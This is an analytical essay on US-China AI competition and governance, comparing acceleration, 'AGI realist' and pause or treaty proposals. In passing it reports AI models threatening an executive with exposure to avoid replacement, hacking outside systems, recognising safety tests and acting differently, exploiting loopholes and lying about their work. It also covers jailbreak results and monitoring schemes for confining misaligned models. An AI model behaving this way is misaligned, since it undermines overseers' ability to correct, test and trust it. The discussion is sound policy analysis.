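Anthropic argues that near-parity between the United States and China would weaken safety, because companies in both countries would feel pressure to release models sooner and with less testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Amodei's account of the arguments against American AI bills is some evidence that governments would hesitate for this reason. Anthropic gives no example of a laboratory that cut its testing because a Chinese competitor was close.

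It also does not say how much of a 12-to-24-month lead anyone should give up for safety. It no longer mentions Amodei's six months, only "breathing room" for making rules. According to Thorbecke, Anthropic said a month later that slowing development "would likely be a good thing", though it thought a pause would be extremely hard to enforce.

### The evidence on Chinese safety practices

If Chinese laboratories are less careful than American ones, who leads matters more. Anthropic reports that as of 2025 only 3 of the 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results, and that none had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks.

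This count covers only what companies disclose, and a laboratory can run tests without publishing them. The non-profit Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), which gave failing grades to the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Zhipu, includes a similar warning. The institute scored companies partly on self-governance and information sharing, norms that are much weaker in Chinese corporate culture. It added that China already regulates advanced AI, so its companies have less need to govern themselves.

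The count is also out of date. Thorbecke cites a newer one by the research group Concordia AI, which found that five of ten leading Chinese developers had reported safety results with a release in the past year, while the other five had reported none. The two counts cover different companies, so comparing them gives only a rough idea of the trend.

Anthropic's other main figure concerns jailbreaking, which means wording a request to get round a model's safeguards. It comes from NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (September 2025). CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the American government's AI testing centre. When its staff used one common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models evaluated, complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American reference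 models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from a user's task.

A gap that wide is good evidence that R1-0528 was much easier to misuse, but it does not show that all Chinese models were equally weak, since CAISI tested models from only one Chinese developer. The centre also had a political brief. The administration had directed it to evaluate Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates".

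The size of the gap depends on the test. In *Testimony of Jack Clark*, Clark (2025) gave Congress results from Anthropic, which he co-founded. Anthropic had asked several models 24 expert-level questions about biological weapons. R1-0528 refused 4 of them. Two American models, both versions of Claude, refused 13 and 12, but still answered about half of the questions.

Both tests measure whether a model helps a malicious user, which is a separate problem from loss of control. Clark also described an experiment in which Claude learned that an executive planned to replace it and sometimes threatened to reveal the executive's affair. He said models from every major laboratory behaved similarly. He told Congress that America could manage this kind of risk at home but not in China. That claim became harder to believe in 2026, when Anthropic's own models broke into outside systems during tests.

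Some models also recognise safety tests and change their behaviour in response. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, measured this awareness at 60 per cent for the Chinese model Kimi K2.6. Good test results may therefore overstate how safely such a model behaves in ordinary use.

A company's nationality is also a poor guide to its safety record. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked Anthropic highest, and its three failing grades went to xAI from the United States, DeepSeek from China and Mistral from France. An American lead would do less for safety if xAI held it than if Anthropic did.

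None of these figures tests Anthropic's claim about near-parity, because they compare different companies, and the claim is about how a single company behaves as its lead shrinks.

### A race to win and a race to survive

Mark Beall (2025), a former Pentagon official, argues in his May talk *DoD & AGI Preparedness* that Americans are confusing two races. One is with China for economic and military supremacy, and he thinks America should win it. The other is the race to superintelligence, which he says sets "humanity against time". He argues that a country that reaches superintelligence first gains nothing if it cannot control it.

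Beall sorts his proposals under "protect, promote, and prepare". To protect American technology, he wants stricter chip controls, security rules for the laboratories and limits on publishing the weights of powerful models. To promote it, he wants deregulation, faster military adoption and exports. Aschenbrenner had warned against building computing clusters in the Gulf monarchies, but Beall thinks America might need 20 more deals like its agreement with the United Arab Emirates, provided they have proper security. To prepare, he wants the government to run classified tests for loss of control, and he wants alignment research funded on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

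Beall told this audience that the AGI race with China "cannot be won", "only survived". He called for a grand bargain with Beijing and a treaty on AGI, and he said the government should have plans to nationalise AI development if it threatened the constitutional order. Less than four weeks later he testified before the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025), at a hearing on why American AI must lead. His opening statement still included the two races and the classified tests, but it left out the treaty and nationalisation. He now proposed only a "narrow dialogue" with China, and only if uncontrollable systems seemed imminent.

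The distinction is useful because a government can want to beat China in trade and weapons without wanting anyone to build superintelligence soon. But the same companies run both races with the same chips, and a model that writes better military software may also be better at AI research. Accelerating one race, as Beall proposes, would therefore speed up the other. His classified tests might show officials where to stop, but only if models do not behave better when they recognise a test.

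In *America First Meets Safety First*, Miles Brundage and Grace Werner (2025) agree that America should lead but think it cannot lead alone for long. Brundage was OpenAI's senior adviser for AGI readiness until October 2024. The two explicitly reject Amodei's unipolar world. They argue that powerful AI takes skilled researchers and a great deal of computing power, and that China already has the researchers, while export controls can only delay its access to the computing power. They add that a tenfold increase in computing power improves performance much less than tenfold, so America cannot rely on scale to stay far ahead.

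Brundage and Werner proposed a "dual-track" strategy of competing with China while agreeing with it on safeguards against catastrophe. Washington would first reassure Beijing that it does not mean to undermine the Communist Party's rule. If the Party came to see American AI as a threat to its survival, it might neglect safety, invade Taiwan sooner or build a giant data centre faster than America could. The two governments could check an agreement by tracking the use of computing power, drawing on Cold War experiments in verifying nuclear treaties. Brundage and Werner thought Donald Trump's taste for deals made an agreement more likely than it looked.

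They disagree with Amodei largely about how soon AI will change the balance of power. He conceded to ChinaTalk that China would probably catch up in chips within 10 to 15 years, but called that "almost irrelevant" because he expected the critical period to come by 2030 at the latest. If he is right, export controls only need to delay China. If the change is slower, America will have to live with a China that has very capable AI, and the terms on which they coexist will matter more than a few years' delay.

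They also disagree about when to negotiate. Anthropic thinks talks on safety will go best once America is far ahead. Brundage and Werner want a deal before Beijing fully mobilises its industry, which it might do in response to an American attempt to pull away. There is some sign of the distrust they fear. Thorbecke reports that a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster warned that safety talks could become another means of containing China. Yet the two governments agreed in 2026 to resume official talks after a two-year break, so export controls have not made diplomacy impossible.

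### A coalition in place of a government project

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposed a coalition of democracies that would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely with each other and deny them to adversaries. He supported two bills before Congress, MATCH and OVERWATCH, as a first step and asked allied governments to consider similar measures. The coalition would also produce drones and cyber defences together, share intelligence, and agree on common safety rules so that companies would not face different rules in each country.

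Aschenbrenner had offered non-democracies a share of the benefits if they gave up their own superintelligence projects. Amodei would also admit non-democracies, and ideally the whole world, but they would have to reject AI-powered repression. This condition is nearly the opposite of Brundage and Werner's reassurance to Beijing, because the Communist Party would have to change how it governs to join. Amodei wants the coalition to "contain and outcompete" regimes that refuse.

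Amodei also asks for limits on democratic governments, including a ban on the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons. He trusts neither governments nor companies with full control of AI, whereas Aschenbrenner thought a government-led project was the only responsible choice. Under Amodei's plan, private companies would keep building AI, overseen by a regulator modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test every model above a set level of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release.

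In 2025 Anthropic supported laws requiring companies to disclose their safety procedures, and Clark asked Congress to build up the government's capacity to test models. By September 2026 Amodei had gone much further and was calling for AI development itself to slow down.

### Commercial interests

Many of these policies would also help Anthropic's business. Export controls handicap its Chinese competitors and leave more chips for American buyers. Clark told the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party that every frontier company had repeatedly underestimated how many chips it needed. Action against distillation would protect Anthropic's models from cheap imitation, and export promotion would bring it customers. Clark also asked for faster government purchasing of AI, and in the same testimony he advertised Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's model already in use at all 18 American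 intelligence agencies.

Mandatory testing, by contrast, could delay Anthropic's own releases, though it might burden less careful competitors more. Companies on the other side also have interests. Nvidia, which wants to sell more chips to China, argues that restrictions only create customers for Huawei.

The table shows how each of them treats Aschenbrenner's three tenets.

| Who | Is superintelligence a national security matter? | Must America lead? | How should it handle the risks? | Main requests |
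|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | Yes | Yes, ideally by two years | Spend part of the lead on alignment | Secure laboratories, a government-led project, an offer to China once America is clearly winning |
| Amodei and Anthropic | Yes | Yes, with other democracies and by 12 to 24 months | Mandatory testing, with power to block releases | Tighter chip controls, action against distillation, AI exports, a coalition of democracies |
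| Beall | Yes | Yes in trade and weapons, but nobody can win a race to superintelligence | Classified tests and far more alignment research | Chip controls, military adoption, a treaty with China, nationalisation as a last resort |
| Brundage and Werner | Yes | Yes, but without a monopoly | Agree on safeguards with China | Reassurance to Beijing and a deal that both sides can verify |

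## The case for acceleration

Accelerationists want AI built as fast as possible and regard rules and delay as the main danger. Like AGI realists, they want America to stay ahead, but they see little reason to give up any of that lead for caution. They argue that delay leads to avoidable deaths, slows growth and gives China an opening, and that the catastrophe others fear is speculative. An online movement that flourished in 2023 and 2024 held this view, as have the Trump administration and its allies in the technology industry.

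### An online movement and a government policy

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began on Twitter in 2022. The name parodies effective altruism. Its best-known advocate posted as "Beff Jezos" until December 2023, when Forbes identified him as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. Verdon argued from thermodynamics that life and markets both capture energy and use it to build more complex things, and that people should let this process run instead of trying to steer it. In October 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen took similar ideas to a wider audience in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. He wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder".

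The movement wrote mostly about energy, markets and the future of civilisation, and much less about rivalry between states, which is where official policy starts. In the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025), three senior officials describe a race for "global dominance" that America must win, just as it won the space race. They promise an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance "all at once".

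The first part of the plan aims to remove rules. The government would ask businesses which federal regulations hold them back, and agencies would consider a state's AI laws before giving it AI funding. The second part would exempt many data centres from environmental reviews, open federal land to them and expand the electricity grid. Under the third part, the Commerce Department would help companies offer allies complete export packages of American chips, models and applications, on the theory that countries that cannot buy American technology will buy from America's rivals. CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI* lists three accompanying executive orders, on data centre permits, exports and "woke AI" in government.

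Verdon's followers would see a large role for government in the plan. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in a database of AI policies, classifies the plan as applying mainly to the government rather than to private companies. Most of the plan's recommendations assign tasks to federal agencies.

### What delay would cost

Roughly 60 million people die each year, so if advanced AI could eventually prevent one death in ten, each year of delay would mean six million more deaths. But this estimate omits any benefits of delay. With about eight billion people alive, a year's delay that lowered the chance of human extinction by a tenth of a percentage point would save eight million lives on average, more than the six million lost. These figures are only illustrative, but they show that the argument for acceleration based on lives saved works only if the risk of extinction is tiny or delay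 does little to reduce it.

Accelerationists also object that rules protect large companies. A start-up needs much the same lawyers and paperwork as Google but has far less revenue to pay for them. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that onerous regulation would "unfairly benefit incumbents", and the Action Plan encourages open-weight models partly so that start-ups need not depend on a big supplier. Trump has argued nearly the opposite, asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". Either man could be right about a particular rule. Amodei's proposed tests would spare most start-ups because they would apply only above a set level of computing power.

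Much therefore depends on whether the fears are speculative. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, attributes them to a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex". The warnings could be true whoever funds them. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, makes a better argument in the company's August 2026 essay, *The Future is for Everyone*. He points out that people have been able to synthesise harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so. He would change course if harmful examples began to appear.

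Waiting for examples is sensible when the first harms are likely to be small, but it is much riskier with an engineered pandemic, where the first example might kill millions. In cybersecurity, examples have already appeared. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) notes that Zuckerberg published the essay days after a Meta model hacked another company.

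### Trump's statements in September 2026

Basu calls Trump an accelerationist "from the start", but Trump's language became much stronger in September 2026. Two days after Amodei published his call for slower development, Trump wrote on social media that the idea of AI taking over the world was a "HOAX". ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports that he added that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" and that only China was happy about the campaign against AI and data centres.

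*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes his slogan, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and argues that at most one country could win the race and that the winner might not be the United States. The slogan also assumes the race has a finish line, which Anthropic does not expect.

Trump has been more willing to control AI companies than these posts suggest. He boasted that his administration had stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things, and the government had temporarily banned one of the company's more advanced models. But in September he rejected control by general rules, which would bind a president as well as a company.

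Trump's stated reason was that such limits could let China overtake America. When he returned to office in 2025, he revoked the Biden administration's executive order on AI oversight. ABC News reported that he did not issue a fuller order of his own until June 2026, more than 16 months later.

### Zuckerberg's balance of power

Zuckerberg's essay is the fullest recent defence of rapid AI development by someone who takes superintelligence seriously. He accepts that people might lose control of it, but thinks it would make matters worse to follow the usual proposal of having a few careful laboratories perfect one benevolent system. He argues that people want different things, so no single system could be benevolent to everyone. He would instead give everyone a superintelligent agent and let the agents check one another, as competing interests do in a democracy.

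He uses lawyers as an example. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win cases that deserved to lose, but if everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are today. He makes the same argument about cybersecurity. One person with a superintelligent hacker could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, defenders would find and repair the holes first.

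The comparison works where defence is about as easy as attack. A court hears both sides before it decides, and a company can patch its software in hours. Vaccinating a population takes much longer, and an attacker with a new virus needs to succeed only once. Zuckerberg proposes restricting the physical materials and approving new treatments faster. Both would help, but they are ordinary regulation and public health, and neither results from giving everyone an agent.

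He also describes one way his balance could fail. A self-improving AI might get 100 times more intelligence from each gigawatt of power, and could then outweigh everyone else combined using a fraction of the world's computers. He wants Meta and like-minded companies to build enough computing capacity to keep up in self-improvement while still devoting most of it to people's own goals. That would require a great deal of coordination among competitors, though his plan otherwise relies on competition.

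Zuckerberg reasons that if billions of people adopt AI agents and scrutinise them, developers must have solved alignment, because people won't trust an agent that works against them. But people can judge only the behaviour they see. Some models already behave differently when they recognise a test, and a popular agent might do the same.

Meta argues that competitors copy innovations within months, that even a two-month advantage is "incredibly valuable", and that delaying American releases by a month could put leadership at risk. It proposes that laboratories give the government unfinished versions of new models, so that officials can repair critical systems before the public release. Zuckerberg concedes that if American laboratories extend their lead by more than a few months, taking more time over new risks "may lead to safer solutions". Aschenbrenner makes the same argument for a lead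 on a larger scale.

### Could faster development steady relations between powers?

The political scientist Sarah Kreps wants speed for the sake of stability, while most accelerationists want it so that America can win. Her essay for RAND's collection starts from Robert Jervis's observation that the security dilemma is worst when states cannot tell what their rivals can do or intend. This is harder to tell with AI than with nuclear weapons, because satellites can count missile silos, but progress in AI is hidden in private code, data and computing clusters.

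Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI arrives, when rival governments have to guess at each other's progress. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty contributed to crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A shorter period would leave less time for wrong guesses. Once AGI arrived, it could forecast how an adversary would react to a blockade or what sanctions would do to both economies. If both sides used similar forecasts, they would be less likely to misread each other.

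Kreps puts full AGI 15 to 30 years away and assumes that governments can see enough of each other's progress, from published test results or the size of computing clusters, to update their expectations. She admits that this openness is a prisoner's dilemma, since a state that reveals its progress loses out if the other hides its own. She also objects to treating AGI as a secret weapon for whoever builds it first, so her argument only partly supports a president who says that whoever wins AI wins.

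Her historical comparison is weaker than it seems. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, so the Korean War and the Cuban missile crisis came after both sides had the weapon, and uncertainty continued after the technology arrived. Her argument also depends on her timetable, because going faster might remove a decade of guessing if AGI is 20 years away, but very little if it is two years away.

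Miles Brundage, who thinks it is about that close, makes the opposing case in the same collection. He says competition already leads companies to cut corners. They typically gave outside testers a few days or weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier they had sometimes held models back for many months. He attributes part of the change to better testing methods and part to competition. The collection's editors point out that competition may also make companies and governments more secretive. Kreps's argument depends on having both speed and openness, but a race tends to produce speed without openness.

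### Where accelerationists and realists agree

The two camps would build much the same things in America, and disagree mainly about what should happen inside them.

| Issue | Accelerationists | AGI realists |
|---|---|---|
| Energy and data centres | Build quickly, with fewer permits | The same |
| American primacy | Yes, through speed and exports | Yes, with enough of a lead to spend some on safety |
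| Loss of control | A hoax (Trump in September 2026), or a risk that many competing agents would contain (Zuckerberg) | A real danger that may require slowing down |
| Laboratory security | Voluntary cooperation with the government | Defences that can stop the most capable states |
| Chip sales to China | Divided | Tight controls |
| Binding safety rules | Opposed to nearly all | Mandatory tests (Amodei) or a government-led project (Aschenbrenner) |

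The Action Plan never mentions AGI or superintelligence, which realists consider the whole reason for the race. It acknowledges that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular answer. It would fund research on understanding and controlling AI systems, which it presents mainly as a way to make AI dependable enough for military use. Government experts would also work with developers to test whether frontier models can help with cyberattacks and weapons.

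The plan requires data centres that can resist the most capable foreign states, the security standard Aschenbrenner wanted, but only for military and intelligence work. The laboratories where companies develop the models would get help and advice instead. Realists would object that spies could still copy the models from those laboratories, however secure the military data centres were.

Accelerationists disagree about selling chips to China. The Action Plan and Zuckerberg both favour export controls, and the plan suggests checking the location of advanced chips to prevent smuggling. Nvidia wants to sell more to China, arguing that customers will otherwise turn to Huawei. The plan uses the same argument for exports to allies, so it needs a reason to reject it for China. Its reason, which the realists share, is that computing power would strengthen an adversary's armed forces.

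The opposition to binding rules has at least one exception, in biology. The plan would require federally funded research institutions to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers, and it calls for enforcement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation".

### Does regulation lose the race?

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) tests the accelerationists' claim by their own standard, national security. Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, calls the claim the "Regulation Sacrifice." It is the view that each month of extra speed adds more to security than removing any risk through oversight would, so a country should win first and regulate later. This makes sense only if three things are true.

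1. A burst of speed produces a lasting lead.
2. Rules slow developers enough to matter.
3. Reaching the frontier first adds more security than hasty deployment takes away.

Abiri disputes the first by citing Stanford's AI Index. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models' answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. The lead shrank even though America had about ten times China's AI computing capacity and $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion. Methods spread through open models and researchers who change jobs, and the cost of matching an earlier model falls quickly.

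These figures show convergence, but they probably exaggerate it. When two models approach full marks on a test, the gap between their scores shrinks even if one is much better at harder work. A gap in scores also doesn't measure how many months the follower needs to catch up.

On the second point, Abiri argues that good rules can help an industry because investors and companies dislike legal uncertainty. Abiri says environmental standards did not destroy the car industry and helped create Tesla and the Chinese carmaker BYD. Research on environmental rules has generally found small effects on competitiveness. But a car model sells for years, while an AI model may lead its rivals for only two months, in which case a one-month review would use up half of that lead.

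Third, Abiri expects that deregulating for speed will leave a country more exposed to cyberattacks and disinformation in the near term, to biological weapons after that, and eventually to AGI that nobody can control. Rivals would soon have the same dangerous capabilities. Each government would cite the other's haste as a reason to drop its own safeguards, and both would end up less safe, hence the title. Abiri concedes that sacrificing safety might be rational if a single year of superiority brought decisive benefits.

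An accelerationist can answer the first point that if leads last only months, a country has to keep renewing them, and each delay matters more. Zuckerberg reasons this way when he puts such a high value on two months. On security, he argues that defenders need the newest models before attackers get them, and that falling behind in AI would be a larger and longer-lasting danger than any particular problem in developing it.

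The reply about short leads is sound for business, since customers pay for whichever model is best this month, but it doesn't support the promise to regulate later. A country that must renew its lead every two months never reaches the point where it has won and can be careful. Accelerationists who give this answer need to defend going without strict rules indefinitely, as Zuckerberg nearly does with his argument about a balance of power.

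His estimate of the harm from a month's delay also fails to distinguish delaying release from delaying development. A laboratory that waits a month before selling a model can meanwhile use it for its own research. It loses revenue and perhaps customers, which will eventually limit how many chips it can buy. A rule that halted training would do far more harm than one that required tests before release.

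China's experience is some evidence against the claim that regulation makes a country lose the AI race. In 2023 Beijing dropped a proposal to license all generative AI services in advance, which suggests that it too worried about slowing its companies down. But it kept strict content rules, compulsory algorithm filings and security assessments, and Chinese developers narrowed the gap with America while complying with them.

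## The case for a pause or a ban

Accelerationists and AGI realists both want America to reach superintelligence before China does. Supporters of a pause think neither country should build it yet, because nobody knows how to make it pursue its makers' goals. A system with other goals would be as dangerous to the country that built it as to that country's enemies. Some supporters would accept a halt of a few months, while others want a ban that could last for decades.

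### Whether the builder's nationality matters

Engineers build a modern AI model by running a training process that adjusts billions of numbers until the model's answers score well. They do not write its behaviour line by line, and nobody can set its goals by editing the numbers by hand. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) conclude in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that developers cannot predict with any certainty how a model will act in situations unlike those it was trained on. The researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded.

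Training rewards a model's behaviour, and many different goals could produce the same behaviour. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and with nobody able to switch the system off. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would therefore have reason to seek power and resist correction, even if it had nothing against people.

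Scher and colleagues point out that developers have yet to solve much easier problems. Users can still talk models into answering forbidden requests, and models sometimes exploit loopholes in their tasks or lie about what they have done. These failures show that current methods are unreliable, though better ones may exist. Engineers usually find better methods by learning from accidents, but an accident with a superintelligence might leave nobody able to correct it.

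If alignment fails, an American superintelligence is no better for Americans than a Chinese one. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026) concludes that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. Miotti runs ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban.

This conclusion holds only if alignment is almost certain to fail. If alignment had a nine in ten chance of success, then in nine cases out of ten it would matter which country built the AI, and Aschenbrenner's fear of a permanent dictatorship would apply in each of those cases. Yudkowsky thinks failure is almost certain, but Scher and colleagues also make an argument that holds even if the risk is much lower. They say a 10 per cent chance of extinction would be unacceptable from any other technology. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38 per cent of AI researchers put the chance of an extremely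 bad outcome at 10 per cent or more, assuming that AI comes to outperform people at every task.

A realist can accept the 10 per cent risk and still want to continue if the alternative is China building superintelligence at the same risk. The weaker argument therefore supports a pause only if China stops too, which is why most recent proposals are for treaties.

### From a six-month pause to a conditional ban

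The first well-known proposal came in March 2023, days after OpenAI released GPT-4. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, and governments would impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. The signatories noted that society had already held back other dangerous technologies, such as human cloning.

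More than 31,000 people signed, but the leading laboratories kept going and no government stopped them. The request itself was also flawed, because it set a minimum of six months but did not say what should happen if the safety problems were still unsolved by then.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, set no time limit on the halt they call for in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques" would kill everyone. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, an online supplement, they say that world leaders who believed this would want to stop for their own countries' sake, and that the open question is whether leaders will come to believe it. Because a reckless government might still go ahead, they want close monitoring and strict enforcement. They also published *A Tentative Draft of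 a Treaty, with Annotations*, where they admit they are not well versed in international law.

In October 2025 a much broader group backed a ban. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* is a call to prohibit its development until two conditions are met:

- "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably"
- "strong public buy-in".

Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also named Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, among the signatories. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. More than 70,000 people have now signed.

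Broad support was easier to get because the statement is short. It leaves open who would judge the scientific consensus, and whether the public has to agree in every country or only in those that build AI. Scher and colleagues suggest more specific conditions: waiting until alignment researchers have been solving problems for years and agree on which methods work, and until a globally monitored project exists to build the AI. But researchers might struggle to establish that record without access to systems more capable than today's.

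### Counting operations and chips

A treaty has to limit something that inspectors can measure. Nobody can reliably predict which abilities a training run will produce, but inspectors can estimate how many operations it takes. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. Some freely available models have already used more than 10^24 operations, and DeepSeek's R1 took about four times that many. People could keep using existing models. MIRI's *Summary* adds a limit of 10^23 operations on post-training, the further training a model gets after its main run.

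Enforcing the limits requires knowing where the chips are. The United States and China would lead the search for existing ones, using sales records, electricity consumption, intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and surprise inspections. Inspectors at the factories would track new ones. Anyone with more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in a monitored data centre. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their top speed, they would need about two years to reach the banned amount of training.

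Once inspectors have found the chips, they must check what the chips are doing. At first they would need continuous access to the buildings, but tamper-resistant devices on the chips could later do some of the checking. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) makes a similar distinction between ways to check where chips are. Physical inspections could start immediately but require access to data centres, while chips that report their own location would let inspectors check remotely.

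Scher and colleagues want other countries to stop along with the United States, because they estimate that stopping alone would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If China also stopped but nobody enforced the ban elsewhere, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years. They therefore propose offering other states security and access to permitted AI, denying chips to those that refuse to join, and imposing sanctions if necessary. As a last resort, members could disrupt a forbidden project by other means.

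MIRI acknowledges that its plan would give up America's lead and many benefits of better AI, cost the industry money and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. Governments could also abuse the new powers. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* answers a similar fear by comparing chip controls with American rules for addictive medicines, which require factories and pharmacies to register and accept inspections. The comparison works for chips, because a few factories make them and most go to large companies, but it works less well for MIRI's proposed limits on research, which would have officials question scientists about their work.

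### Plan A and a one-month convention

Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group. In July 2026 the group published *AI 2040*, a scenario subtitled "Plan A", in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. Without the agreement, companies would have built it in 2030. The group recommends this plan but does not predict that governments will follow it. Kokotajlo told Semafor that he and his colleagues are "not exactly de-growthers". They want the benefits of AI and think a slower approach is more likely to deliver them.

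*Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a contributor to the scenario, explains how the deal would work. The two governments would first take joint control of the supply of new chips and trace existing ones through sales records. The group estimates that the governments could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips this way. They would then move the chips to licensed data centres called "whitesites", where each side's auditors could see what the other was doing. The monitoring equipment would take one or two years to develop.

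The plan lets companies such as Anthropic and Alibaba keep training models, up to a capability limit that both countries raise together. The countries stop raising it in the mid-2030s, when models are roughly as capable as the most brilliant humans. Millions or billions of copies of these models then work on alignment, along with medicine and most other problems, until around 2040. Researchers would have more capable systems than they would under a complete ban.

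Those systems might themselves be misaligned, so the plan relies on keeping them confined. The data centres' outside connections are so slow that copying out a model's weights would take decades. AI systems from other companies and countries watch for suspicious behaviour and alert human monitors. *Introducing Plan A* concedes that none of this would contain a true superintelligence, so the plan stops development before that point.

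China might agree to a pause or a ban because it is behind, so an enforced tie would improve its position. A realist will ask why America, which is ahead, should accept one. In the scenario, America accepts because its leaders become convinced that they are losing control of the technology and cannot regulate it while the race continues.

In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo himself puts the chance of Plan A happening at 5 to 20 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe at about 15 per cent even if it does. A reader who commented on the group's announcement doubted that private companies would survive the deal, arguing that a government that believed in superintelligence strongly enough to make one with China would hardly leave the technology in private hands.

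The philosopher William MacAskill has proposed a much shorter pause in a research note in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026). A panel of experts, guided by technical tests, would declare that an intelligence explosion was beginning. The United States would then stop frontier development for one month and hold an international convention. Other countries could send delegates if they also paused and let others verify that they had. The convention would draft treaties on further AI development and on what might follow from it, such as new weapons and claims to resources in space.

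A country several months ahead would keep most of its lead through a one-month pause, so Washington would give up much less under this proposal than under a ban. But a month is very little time to draft so many treaties, and rivals could use it to try to steal the leader's models. If the intelligence explosion took only weeks, the delegates might arrive too late. Forethought itself says it is unclear whether enforcement would work in practice.

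### The breakout objection

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner calls the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful". He argues that two governments would sign one only if they took superintelligence seriously, but then they would also see that falling a few months behind could leave them permanently weaker. Each would be tempted to cheat and would expect the same of the other. Aschenbrenner thinks breakout, the arms-control term for a sudden dash for a forbidden weapon, would be too easy with AI for any treaty to last.

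He contrasts this with the nuclear agreements of the 1980s, which left each superpower with thousands of warheads. A country that secretly built more would have gained little, because its rival could still destroy it. A third country that built a few bombs could not have overpowered either superpower.

A treaty that abolished all nuclear weapons would have been much less stable, since the first country to rebuild a small arsenal would have faced unarmed rivals. Aschenbrenner thinks an AI treaty would be similarly unstable if a lead of months were decisive. He adds that agreements fail when technology is changing fast, citing the naval limits of the 1920s.

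One reply is that a rush to build superintelligence would be hard to hide. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025) argues that the effort would take enormous amounts of computing power and electricity, and that foreign agencies would notice where well-known researchers went. Chips are also scarce and come from only a few factories. The AI Futures Project estimates that a government that hid 1.5 per cent of its chips would need more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion.

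A country that cheated would also risk losing control of the AI it built, especially if a small, secret team built it in a hurry. AI Frontiers concludes that both countries would rather stop than race if each is reasonably confident that the other has stopped too. The more dangerous racing is, the less reliable inspections need to be. This reply works only on leaders who believe alignment is hard, because a leader who expects to control the system will see only the gains from building it.

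Inspections deal with secret cheating, but a country could expel the inspectors and openly use its data centres for prohibited AI development. Scher and colleagues admit that such a breakout could be quick if existing chips were left in place. If members instead dismantled the chips and the factories, a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild. Plan A is more vulnerable to a breakout because its data centres keep growing. *Additional research for Plan A* discusses Tom Davidson's criticism that the restrained computing power is "dry tinder" that could fuel an intelligence explosion if the deal collapses.

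The same computing power would also help to deter a breakout. If China expelled its inspectors, America could start again within days, using its own large data centres. Plan A is closer to the 1980s treaties than to the abolition of nuclear weapons, because neither side gives up its ability to respond. A defector's head start would last only until the other side noticed and reacted. Aschenbrenner's objection is therefore weaker against a deal between well-equipped equals than against complete disarmament. If the deal collapsed, though, both countries would be in the close race he fears.

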